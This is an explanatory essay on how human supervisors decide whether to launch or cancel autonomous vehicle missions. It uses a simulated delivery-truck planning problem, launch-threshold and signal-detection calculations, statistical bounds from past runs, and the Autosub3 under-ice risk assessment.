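# How human supervisors decide whether to launch or abort an autonomous mission when they know little about the system's competence

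## The supervisor's decision and what is known when it is made

An autonomous vehicle's software chooses its movements, but a human supervisor usually still decides whether it sets off at all. The supervisor does not drive the vehicle or know its software in detail. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of methods for helping people trust such machines appropriately, Israelsen and Ahmed expect that the operators of robotic vehicles will generally be neither computer scientists nor roboticists. The launch decision is the choice to approve or cancel a run before it starts. Aborting a run means stopping it after it has started, although some authors also use "abort" for cancelling a run beforehand.

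Research on the decision takes two approaches. Roboticists try to build systems that forecast their own results and pass the forecast to the supervisor. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how people judge what a machine can do, with or without such a forecast.

### The delivery truck

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately simple example in which an autonomous truck has to carry doughnuts across a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors give some indication of where the gang is. At each time step, the truck's software chooses whether to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. A roundabout route may let the sensors locate the gang before the truck heads for its destination, but it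 takes longer than the direct route, which may lead the truck straight into the gang.

A human dispatcher can only let the run go ahead or cancel it. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the problem that gives the supervisor more control. The vehicle escorts a VIP past a pursuer, and the supervisor can question it about its actions and shift it between a cautious and an aggressive stance. That version also describes the sensors more explicitly. They cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms.

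Before the truck leaves, the dispatcher can see:

- the map of the road network and the destination;
- the starting points of the truck and the gang, at least in the experiment in which volunteers played the dispatcher;
- a self-assessment report, if the system produces one, which tells the dispatcher how well the system expects to do on the coming run.

The dispatcher cannot see:

- the planner, which is the algorithm that works out the truck's moves, or how many moves ahead it searches;
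- the world model, which is the software's internal model of how the truck and the gang will behave;
- the approximations that engineers accepted so that the planner would finish in time, or whether the onboard computer is fast enough for this particular map.

Even the designers lack some of this information. They will have thought about how the truck normally drives and how the gang normally behaves, but may never have considered how unusual weather affects the roadside sensors. Israelsen and colleagues argue that nobody can list every such assumption in advance, let alone check them all before each run.

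Israelsen and Ahmed treat autonomy as delegation. The supervisor hands the machine a task, much as a manager does with a subordinate, and needs to know whether the machine can do it as intended, more than how. They use three older terms for the mistakes people make in doing this. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is deploying it where it does not belong. A dispatcher who approves a run because they overestimate an autonomous truck's abilities is misusing it, and cancelling runs that the truck would have completed is disuse.

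### Competence depends on four things

Competence is the extent to which a system can achieve the required results on a given task in given conditions. The supervisor or another evaluator defines "required" by setting a competence standard, which is the minimum acceptable result. Competence therefore depends on the system, the task, the conditions and the standard, and with the truck it is easy to change one of these without changing the others.

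Trucks that look identical to the dispatcher can perform differently if their planners differ. On a map of 13 intersections, Israelsen and colleagues compared versions of the planner that searched different numbers of moves ahead. Versions that searched six to ten moves ahead performed about equally well, but those that searched only one to three did much worse on the same roads and against the same gang.

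Some changes to the task affect the chance of success, but replacing the doughnuts with bread or medical supplies leaves the problem unchanged. Adding a distant waypoint makes success less likely, as does a late instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes if the designers didn't allow for one.

The conditions alone can determine how likely a mission is to succeed. The same paper runs the best possible driving rule on three road networks, with the same truck and software each time. On one network, the truck cannot reach its destination without being captured. On another, it has a few routes, and success depends on the gang happening to move the right way. On the third, it has several escape routes, and its prospects are good.

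Whether a mission succeeds also depends on the evaluator's standard. A truck that arrives safely after 15 time steps has succeeded if the dispatcher only requires the doughnuts to arrive, but has failed if they must arrive within ten. Other evaluators may use different standards. The bakery's owner might count damaged doughnuts, and a city official might count police tickets.

The question "Is this truck any good?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies the software configuration, the road network, the distance, the payload, the top speed and the temperatures in which the sensors work. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, gives nearly the same definition for what it calls "proficiency": how likely a robot is to accomplish its task and how fully, within what time, across what variations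 in the environment and relative to what standard. It lists time separately, whereas for the truck a deadline is part of the standard. The two definitions cover the same things, but listing time separately is a useful reminder that a dispatcher needs to know when the truck will arrive as well as whether it will.

### The run as a Markov decision process

To compute anything about a coming run, the software needs the problem in mathematical form. The usual form is a Markov decision process, a description of a task as a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

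- *States*, the situations that can arise. For the truck, a state is the pair of positions of truck and gang.
- *Actions*, here the five moves.
- *Transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. In some of the calculations the truck reaches the intersection it aims for with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one. The gang's movements are random too.
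- *Rewards*, numbers that express how good or bad each step is. The truck gets −100 for every time step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches it and +1000 when it reaches the destination.

"Markov" means the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there.

A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. The planner's job is to find a policy whose expected total reward is as high as possible. In the standard formulation later rewards count for less, so the quantity to maximise is the average value of

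r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For small problems an exact method exists that works through every state and action. For large ones it takes too long, and the planner has to settle for an approximate policy.

Once there is a policy, the computer can simulate the run. It places the truck and the gang at their starting points, looks up the policy's action, draws the next state at random according to the transition probabilities, records the reward and repeats until the truck arrives or the gang catches it. The result is the sum of the rewards, this time without discounting. Four steps on the road followed by arrival give 1000 − 400 = 600, while four steps followed by capture give −1000 − 400 = −1400. Arrival after exactly ten steps gives zero, so a standard of "at least break even" means "deliver within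 ten steps".

Chance enters at every step, so one simulated run says little and the computer repeats the exercise many times. In one typical case Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with an optimal policy, and the truck reached its destination slightly less often than the gang caught it. No better planner could have helped, since the map and the starting points made the task that hard. (They go on to condense such results into a single outcome score.)

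The rewards deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Israelsen and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, for illustration. Each step subtracts 100 points, so a safe delivery after 21 steps totals 1000 − 2100 = −1100, the same as when the gang catches the truck after one step. A policy built on this scale will take risks to save time, as the paper points out. The VIP version of the problem subtracts only 1 point per step, so the same 21-step trip would total +979 and delay barely lowers the score. A dispatcher who cares mainly about not losing the cargo would want to know which scale the engineers used, but the map doesn't show it.

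The calculations also assume that the truck has the gang's exact location, which keeps the mathematics simple. In the story, it has only a rough estimate. A truck with a rough estimate can do no better than one with the exact location if both follow the best policy available to them, so the simplified results probably overstate how well the truck in the story would do.

### Why one good run misleads

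A dispatcher who has watched the truck escape the gang has less reason to think it is good at evading gangs than if a human driver had done the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued since 2017 that people "mistake performance for competence" in machines. When we see a person do one thing well, we can judge fairly well what else that person can do. The same inference fails for an AI program, whose abilities may be far narrower than those of any person with the same skill.

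For example, a truck planner that looked nine moves ahead did very well on the 13-intersection map. On a map of 45 intersections, Israelsen and colleagues found that planners looking seven and ten moves ahead did far worse than one looking 25 ahead. A person who could outwit the gang on the small map would presumably cope with the larger one, though less smoothly.

Experiments suggest that people may generalise even more freely about machines than about each other. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on four topics and estimate how another person or an AI system had done after each set. The researchers had matched the AI systems to the human partners for accuracy on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat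 them by only 0.8. Participants who saw the true scores after every set corrected their estimates quickly at first but improved little after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. They also expected strength in one topic to extend to the others much more for an AI than for a person, although the real pattern of strengths was about the same for both.

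This kind of error affects which jobs people hand over. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people inferring, from what a language model got right or wrong, where else it would succeed. People made these inferences in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not match them. Where mistakes are costly, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

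One explanation is that people judge AI systems by comparison with themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study, participants' average predictions of an AI system's choices were much closer to people's choices than to the system's. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) builds a model on the similar idea that people judge how hard a task is for a machine partly by how hard it is for a person. If so, a failure on an easy task should reduce confidence more than a failure on a hard one. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues planted errors in an AI's diagrams and tested 577 people. More errors led to less use, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

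Most of this work concerns chatbots and question-answering, so applying it to a dispatcher is an inference. The study closest to the truck case is *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which used a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Trust that people formed on one task carried over to others in a fairly predictable way, and models that let trust vary with the task described this better than the prevailing models. So people's trust in a vehicle depends on the task. But predictable trust can still be misplaced, and a dispatcher needs to know whether the truck will manage the next map.

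### Before, during and after a run

The evidence available also depends on when the system's competence is assessed. Norton and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assessment. Assessment before a task yields predictions, assessment during it allows a change of plan, and assessment afterwards informs later decisions. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, likewise want robots to assess themselves at all three stages.

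After a delivery, the dispatcher has a full record and can ask whether the truck needs better software or hardware. But the record covers only one run, and the truck may have got through by luck, for example because a motorcycle broke down. Israelsen and colleagues simulated one run on each of 341 random road networks, and some runs succeeded even where the forecast was poor.

During a run, the record of events is incomplete but up to date. If the system receives a report that a road has closed, it can compare what has happened so far with what its model predicted and revise the forecast for the rest of the run.

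Before the run starts, there is no record of it. The dispatcher has the map, whatever is known from earlier runs and tests, and perhaps a report based on simulations. Those simulations come from the same world model that the dispatcher cannot inspect.

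## How likely success must be before launching is worth it

Suppose the dispatcher has estimated the probability, p, that the coming run will succeed. Whether p is high enough to launch depends on the stakes. A 70% chance of success may justify sending medicine that a patient needs tonight, but not risking an expensive truck to deliver doughnuts.

### The launch threshold

The stakes are the gain S if the run succeeds, the loss F if it fails, and the cost C of cancelling, such as a refund to the customer. The usual way to compare launching with cancelling is by expected value, which is the average result over many runs of the same kind.

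- Launching brings S with probability p and −F with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pS − (1 − p)F.
- Cancelling brings −C, however the run would have turned out.

Launching is therefore better when

pS − (1 − p)F > −C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(S + F) > F − C, and so

p > (F − C)/(S + F).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. If a delivery gains 10, a failure loses 40 and cancelling loses 2, the threshold is (40 − 2)/(10 + 40) = 0.76. At p = 0.8, launching breaks even on average (8 − 8 = 0), which is better than losing 2 by cancelling. At p = 0.7, launching loses 5 on average, so the dispatcher should cancel.

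Changing one payoff at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | S | F | C | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.76 |
| More valuable delivery | 20 | 40 | 2 | 0.63 |
| More expensive truck | 10 | 90 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cheap truck | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Costly cancellation | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.60 |

It is easy to mistakenly include in C the profit that a cancelled delivery would have made. The formula already counts that profit as S, so counting it again would raise C to 12 and lower the threshold to 0.56. Failures also differ in size, so F has to be their average loss. If half of all failures are late deliveries that lose 5 and the other half are captures that lose 40, the average loss is 22.5 and the threshold is only 0.63.

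The planner's rewards are no substitute for these payoffs. If cancelling is free, the truck's four-step run (600 for success, −1400 for failure) implies a launch threshold of a 0.70 probability of success. The VIP version's lighter penalty for delay would lower it to about 0.50.

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula, in which treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the truck, B is the difference between a success and a cancellation (12), and H is the difference between a cancellation and a failure (38), so the threshold is again 0.76. Because the threshold depends only on the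 ratio of B to H, a dispatcher who can't assign a value to each outcome can still estimate how many times worse it is to launch a run that fails than to cancel one that would have succeeded. For the truck, it is slightly more than three times worse.

The stakes can make the threshold very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Still, clinicians have made little use of the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. They suggest this is partly because the original model did not explicitly account for differences in how people weigh harms and benefits. For example, a dispatcher who counts the loss of the truck double would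 use F = 80 and need a 0.87 probability of success.

### What a report is worth

The dispatcher may not know p for the particular run. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.4 chance, and the dispatcher cannot tell which is which. With the original payoffs:

- Launching an easy run yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average.
- Launching a hard run yields 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 40 = −20.
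- Launching every run yields the average of the two, −7.5.
- Cancelling every run yields −2.

Without further information, the chance of success is 0.65, which is below 0.76, so the dispatcher should cancel everything and accept −2 per run.

Now suppose a self-assessment report always identifies the type correctly. The dispatcher launches the easy half and cancels the hard half, for an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1.5. The report raises the average by 3.5 per run, so the dispatcher should give up no more than that to get it.

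If the report is right only 80% of the time for each type, a fifth of the runs it labels "easy" are actually hard. The chance of success after an "easy" label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, just above the threshold. Launching those runs yields an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0. After a "hard" label the chance is 0.5, so the dispatcher cancels and loses 2. Each label comes up half the time, so the overall average is −1, which is 1 better per run than without the report.

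At 70% accuracy, the chance of success after an "easy" label is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. This is just below the 0.76 needed to justify launching, so the dispatcher cancels whatever the label and still averages −2. The label is informative but has no value here because it doesn't change the decision. The break-even accuracy is 72%.

A dispatcher choosing between two equally accurate reports should consider which mistakes each one makes. Another report might also be right 70% of the time but recognise 90% of hard runs and only 50% of easy ones. It labels fewer runs "easy", and five-sixths of those labels are correct. Launching those runs yields about 0.83 each, and the average over all runs rises to −1.15.

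The value of knowing the type of run also depends on the stakes. With the cheap truck in the table, the threshold is 0.40, and even hard runs succeed often enough to meet it. A perfect report on the type of run would then be worth nothing, because the dispatcher could do no better than to launch every time.

### Two kinds of mistake

Signal detection theory deals with yes-or-no decisions based on ambiguous evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, apply it to questions such as whether a patient has cancer or an aircraft is fit to fly. For the dispatcher, "yes" means launch, and there are four possible outcomes:

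| | Run would succeed | Run would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | correct launch: +10 | false positive: −40 |
| Cancel | false negative: −2 | correct cancellation: −2 |

Promising-looking runs sometimes fail and unpromising ones sometimes succeed, so no cutoff removes both kinds of error. Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with breast cancer. If doctors follow up every case with at least a 5% probability of cancer, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. Moving the cutoff doesn't make the test better or worse, and only better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other.

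The payoffs determine how likely success must be before a launch is worth it. Suppose a dispatcher relaxes the cutoff slightly and approves another 100 runs, each with a 0.76 chance of success. About 76 succeed, and each is 12 better than a cancellation, for a gain of 912. The other 24 fail, and each is 38 worse, for a loss of 912. The cutoff should therefore be 0.76, because runs with a lower chance of success lose more than they gain on average, and a higher cutoff would exclude some runs that gain more than they lose.

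*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general calculation, which multiplies each of the four payoffs by how often its outcome occurs. With the report that is right 80% of the time, 100 runs produce on average 40 deliveries, 10 failures, 25 cancellations of runs that would have succeeded and 25 cancellations of runs that would have failed. The total is 400 − 400 − 50 − 50 = −100, or −1 per run, as before.

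If most runs would succeed, a dispatcher needs less evidence from the report to approve one. The launch threshold stays at 0.76, because p should already account for the proportion of runs that would succeed.

Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments with explicit payoffs do not easily adjust their cutoff to match those payoffs. A dispatcher has a further handicap because they can see when a launch fails but never find out which of the 50 cancelled runs would have succeeded. Someone who learns only from visible mistakes will probably become too cautious.

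### Delaying, checking or shortening the run

A dispatcher often has options besides go and no-go, such as delay, which Israelsen and colleagues mention. Suppose waiting an hour reduces the payoff by 1, and by then the gang will have moved away and the chance of success will be 0.9. Waiting is then worth 5 − 1 = 4. Launching now at p = 0.8 is worth 0, which is better than cancelling but worse than waiting. In general, if the best alternative to launching now is worth V, the threshold becomes (F + V)/(S + F), which here is 44/50 = 0.88. Being able to abort after the start lowers the threshold, because some runs that would have failed end in a less damaging retreat.

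When a supervisor can gather more evidence before deciding, there is a middle range of success probabilities in which doing so is worthwhile. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical model from 1980 with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. The truck dispatcher's decision has a similar middle range. Suppose the report that is right 80% of the time costs 0.5, and the chance of success before reading it varies with the share of easy runs. The report is worth buying when that chance is between about 0.62 and 0.84. The dispatcher should cancel without buying it below that range and launch without buying it above.

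A shorter run may avoid much of the risk while giving up some of the gain. Dropping a distant waypoint might reduce S from 10 to 7 while raising p from 0.7 to 0.9. The threshold rises to 38/47, or about 0.81, but the shorter run's p exceeds it, whereas the full run's p is below its own threshold.

### Irreplaceable vehicles and harm to other people

Expected value makes most sense for someone who launches many similar runs and can absorb the failures. An owner with one vehicle may lose it before the results average out. If each run has a 0.9 chance of success and any failure destroys the vehicle, the vehicle has a 35% chance of surviving ten runs. The owner can partly correct for this by including in F all the future work that would be lost with the vehicle. But F still doesn't account for the owner's attitude to risk, and two owners with the same F may reasonably disagree about whether to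 accept a small chance of ruin.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes a range from risk neutrality, which judges a decision by its expected cost, to extreme risk aversion, which judges it by its worst possible result. A dispatcher who looked only at the worst case would never launch, since −40 is always possible and is worse than the −2 from cancelling. Conditional value at risk, one measure between these extremes, averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If the dispatcher requires the average of the worst fifth to beat cancelling, the threshold probability of success rises from 0.76 to about 0.95.

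Harm to bystanders raises a different problem because the dispatcher's company collects S, while a pedestrian whom the truck hits bears much of the loss and never agreed to the risk. The formula can include injuries only if someone puts a price on them, and even then a large enough profit would outweigh them. Many people would reject that trade however large the profit. A limit on the chance of injury avoids it, because the limit does not rise with profit.

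### Fixed risk limits

A fixed risk limit is a maximum acceptable probability of failure, set before the launch decision. It can be an input to the planner. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono and Williams, 2014) describes a planner that accepts commands such as reaching a place within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% probability of failure, then looks for a plan that meets both the time limit and the risk limit.

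Sometimes a small change to the plan is enough to keep the risk of failure below a set limit. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) compares two simulated plans for a solar-powered Moon rover. In the plan that ignored risk, the probability of failure peaked at 23%. The plan with a 2% limit kept the rover in sunlight slightly longer and closer to safety at the dangerous points, and the risk stayed below 2% throughout. A supervisor shown only the first plan might have cancelled a mission that needed a modest change of schedule.

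*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) states that the people running most space missions want an explicit limit on the probability of failure rather than an arbitrary penalty for it. Before the Spirit and Opportunity rovers reached Mars in 2004, ground operators compared each spacecraft's probability of a safe landing with a preset minimum, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct its course.

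A limit still implies a penalty for failure. The method of Ono and colleagues finds this penalty by adjusting it until the best plan just meets the limit. The launch formula gives a rough equivalent: with S = 10 and C = 2, a required success rate of 91% corresponds to a loss of about 123, and 96% to a loss of 290. But a fixed limit does not change with S, so it would allow a pointless run with a 99% chance of success and block a rescue with a 90% chance. A limit on each run also lets risk build up. With a 5% chance of loss per run, the chance of losing the vehicle at some point in 20 runs is 64%.

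The operators of Autosub3, a robot submarine belonging to Britain's National Oceanography Centre, dealt with that accumulation by setting limits for whole groups of missions. They had lost its predecessor under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) outlines a risk process in which the owner sets the acceptable risk on purely financial grounds, including the vehicle's cost, its use to date and the owner's appetite for risk.

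For a 2009 expedition beneath Pine Island Glacier, the centre's director accepted a 10% chance of losing the Autosub3 vehicle on the smallest set of missions and 20% on the full set, or 17% and 23% if sea ice was in front of the glacier. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, report that the first estimates were far higher, at 26% to 56% even for the smallest set, depending on whether they were based on the more optimistic or the more pessimistic experts.

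The team reduced the risk instead of cancelling the mission. Engineers redesigned a faulty actuator, and the plan added a first stretch of 28 to 48 kilometres in which the team could monitor the vehicle and still recover it. In the optimistic estimate, the first 30 kilometres accounted for about 10 percentage points of the risk and the next 70 for only about 2, so the riskiest part would be over before the submarine went under the ice. With these changes, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, put the risks at exactly the four accepted levels.

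These limits were somewhat flexible. The director accepted more risk when there was sea ice, even though the planned distance under the glacier was the same, so the difficulty of the task seems to have influenced how much risk was acceptable. The director could also reconsider when circumstances changed. Brito and Griffiths report that after Autosub3 hit the ice on its fourth trip under the glacier, the team estimated a 9% chance of losing it over two more missions to study a newly discovered ridge. The director approved both, and the submarine came back. Its return only weakly supports the estimate, because it would have been likely even if the true risk had been 30%.

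## What past runs and tests say about the next run

To use the launch threshold, a dispatcher must be able to estimate p, the chance that the next run will succeed. A dispatcher who can't see the planner or the world model can still count past results. Suppose the truck has delivered on all 30 of its past runs.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest approach treats every run as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. The dispatcher starts with an opinion about that chance and revises it as results come in. Statisticians usually express the opinion as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. After s real successes and f real failures, the curve becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), and the chance that the next run succeeds is its mean:

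(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Setting a = b = 1 makes every success rate equally likely at the start. Thirty clean runs then give 31/32, or about 0.97.

Supervisors can also do without a starting opinion and find the lowest success rate that could plausibly have produced the truck's record. A truck with success rate p completes n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting p³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.905, so 30 successes in 30 runs still allow a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of successful runs gives nearly the same limit, 10%. The exact calculation is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also handles records that include failures.

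The same calculation gives the number of runs a truck needs to show, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is above a given level:

| Success rate to show | Runs needed, no failures | Runs needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.76 | 11 | 18 |
| above 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| above 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

At one delivery a day, showing a success rate above 0.99 takes ten months without a single failure.

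The two approaches can give different answers about when to launch. With a = b = 1, three clean runs raise the expected chance of success to 4/5, which is above the doughnut truck's threshold of 0.76, whereas the bound passes that threshold only after 11 clean runs. A dispatcher who wants the best average result should use the expected chance, but after three runs it still depends heavily on the starting opinion. Someone who started with a = 1 and b = 4, expecting one success in five, would need 12 clean runs to pass 0.76. The bound is safer for a dispatcher who has no good basis for a starting opinion, or who must justify the launch to someone with a different one.

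Published bounds for the same record can also differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, while the calculation above gives 86.1%. The survey uses a two-sided range, which splits the 5% chance of error between the upper and lower bounds, so its lower bound is stricter.

### Which past runs count

These calculations assume that the next run resembles the earlier ones. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues state the conditions for robots that learn from human demonstrations. One run must not influence another, and nothing relevant may change between runs. Testing into the evening breaks the second condition if the robot's cameras depend on daylight. Testing until the results look good enough also invalidates the bound, so the researchers advise fixing the number of runs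 and the choice of starting conditions in advance.

A truck's delivery record will rarely meet these conditions. If the truck made all 30 deliveries on one afternoon while the gang was out of town, its record contains almost no evidence about how well it can evade the gang.

The reference-class problem is the difficulty of choosing which past cases to compare with the next one. Suppose 28 of the 30 deliveries took place in dry weather and two in rain, and it is raining now. Using all 30 runs gives a lower bound of 0.905 on the probability of success, while using only the two wet runs gives 0.22. There may be no past runs in rain at night on this map. A narrower class is more relevant but contains less evidence, and no formula determines how narrow the class should be.

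Supervisors can compromise by giving less relevant runs less weight. If each dry run counts as a tenth of a wet one, the truck has the equivalent of 4.8 clean runs. With a = b = 1 as the starting point, its expected chance of success is 0.85 and its lower bound is 0.54. Choosing the weight is a judgement, and it assumes that dry runs are at least some guide to wet ones. For the truck planners that worked with 13 intersections but not with 45, a long record on the small map would have been misleading at any weight.

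Software updates raise the same problem. *Physical AI* notes that even changing how often a robot's controller acts, or how many past observations it uses, changes the system under test. A dispatcher who doesn't hear about an update won't know that part of the record may no longer apply.

Pooling results from a fleet of trucks gives supervisors more runs to judge from, but the trucks may share a flaw. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. For example, thirty identical trucks that each complete one run in good weather might all fail in the first snow.

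Sparrow and colleagues also object more broadly that an advanced autonomous system can face too many combinations of circumstances for testers to try even a representative sample, and that nobody knows how often each combination will arise in use. They conclude that testers cannot establish dependability from mission results alone and need to see how the system reaches its decisions, though they exempt simple functions such as anti-lock brakes. This is a strong argument against using a system's record to certify it for every mission, but it is weaker when a dispatcher only needs a reasonable estimate for a run much like the last 30.

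Israelsen and colleagues include past experience among five factors a system should consider when assessing its own competence. They suggest ideas but have no worked-out calculation for three of the factors, including past experience.

### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is a written statement of the conditions in which a system's developers or operators expect it to work. People who know the system better than the dispatcher decide in advance which conditions are close enough to those they have tested. The dispatcher then only has to go through a checklist. For the truck, it might read:

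- The road network has no more than 15 intersections.
- The route is no longer than 20 kilometres.
- The temperature is between −5 and 35 °C, and there is no heavy rain.
- Every roadside sensor along the route is working.
- The software version is the one that the operators tested.

If any answer is no, the dispatcher cancels the run or asks someone who knows more.

*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes the conditions that experts had in mind when they estimated the risk of losing a submarine under sea ice. The ice was in its first year, 0.3 to 2 metres thick, and covered half the surface. Its underside reached down to 15 metres in places, and there were occasional icebergs. The description also specified a support ship able to break two metres of ice at two knots, because the chance of losing a submarine depends partly on whether a ship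 can reach it.

These conditions are the paper's starting point. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each step, then adjusts the estimated risk for thicker ice or a weaker ship. This is more flexible than a checklist, but the tables depend on expert judgement and, according to the paper, the starting case must be close enough to the planned mission to be meaningful.

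A run can pass every item on a checklist and still be unlike any past run. Five conditions with three levels each have 243 combinations, and 30 runs can cover at most 30 of them. The truck may have completed runs in the heat and runs on long routes, but never a long route in the heat. A checklist also leaves out conditions that nobody thought of, and passing it doesn't give the dispatcher a probability of success. A route near the limit might be permitted even though its chance of success is below the launch threshold.

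### Autosub3 under the ice

The operators of the robot submarine Autosub3 had a long record, but none of it came from the conditions they were planning for. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) report that its predecessor, Autosub2, disappeared on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that a technical failure was responsible but could not identify it without the vehicle. The inquiry judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, and put a 52% probability on a fault from manufacture or assembly and 25% on one from maintenance. It also called the lack of a formal procedure for assessing technical risk a major management weakness.

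When the team assessed Autosub3 for Pine Island Glacier, it had data from 43 missions, all in open water. The submarine had survived every one, which puts the loss rate in open water below 6.7% at 95% confidence but gives no figure for ice. Counting losses would therefore have been little help, so the team looked at faults. Brito and Griffiths list 67 faults over about 2,184 kilometres, or one every 32 kilometres. At that rate, a 60-kilometre trip under the ice would produce about two. Autosub2 had averaged one every 42 kilometres, but the team had deliberately put Autosub3 through severe tests.

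A fault that is minor in open water may cause the loss of the vehicle under ice. When an internal network failure made Autosub3 abort a mission, it rose to the surface, which it could not have done under an ice shelf. The team asked eight outside specialists to estimate how likely each of 63 faults would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The centre's own experts assessed the remaining faults.

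The specialists disagreed widely. Their average estimates for a fault under an ice shelf ranged from 7% to 39%. The team sorted them into optimists and pessimists and averaged each group separately. For ice shelves, there were only two optimists and six pessimists. The groups agreed about some of the worst faults. For a loose line that had wrapped around the motor and jammed it, the optimists put the chance of a loss at 98% and the pessimists put it at 83%.

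To turn these judgements into a risk for a planned distance, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard way of calculating survival over time. The usual version reduces the survival probability each time a loss occurs. Theirs reduces it at each fault, in proportion to how likely that fault was to cause a loss:

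S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults up to distance r

Pᵢ is the probability experts assign to fault i causing a loss, and nᵢ is the number of cases in the record still at risk at that distance. If 40 cases are still at risk and a fault has an 80% chance of causing a loss, the survival probability is multiplied by 1 − 0.8/40 = 0.98.

The redesigned actuator and the monitored first stretch of each trip brought the estimates down to levels the centre's director had accepted, but the revised figures relied on two favourable assumptions. The team deleted the faults from the mission in which the old actuator had failed, because it believed it fully understood and had fixed the problem. It also assumed that the submarine would complete ten upcoming short missions without a fault. The fault list gives reason for caution about repairs, since a newly designed rudder actuator had failed on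 its first mission and left the submarine circling at depth.

The planners had also assumed that the seabed under the glacier was fairly flat, but the ridge that Autosub3 discovered on its fourth trip was about 300 metres high. The collision on that trip happened 55 kilometres from the edge of the ice, after the submarine's collision avoidance failed. The optimistic curve had put most of the risk in the first 30 kilometres. That curve was based on faults in open water, where there is no ice to hit, so it could not reflect the danger of a collision deep inside the cavity.

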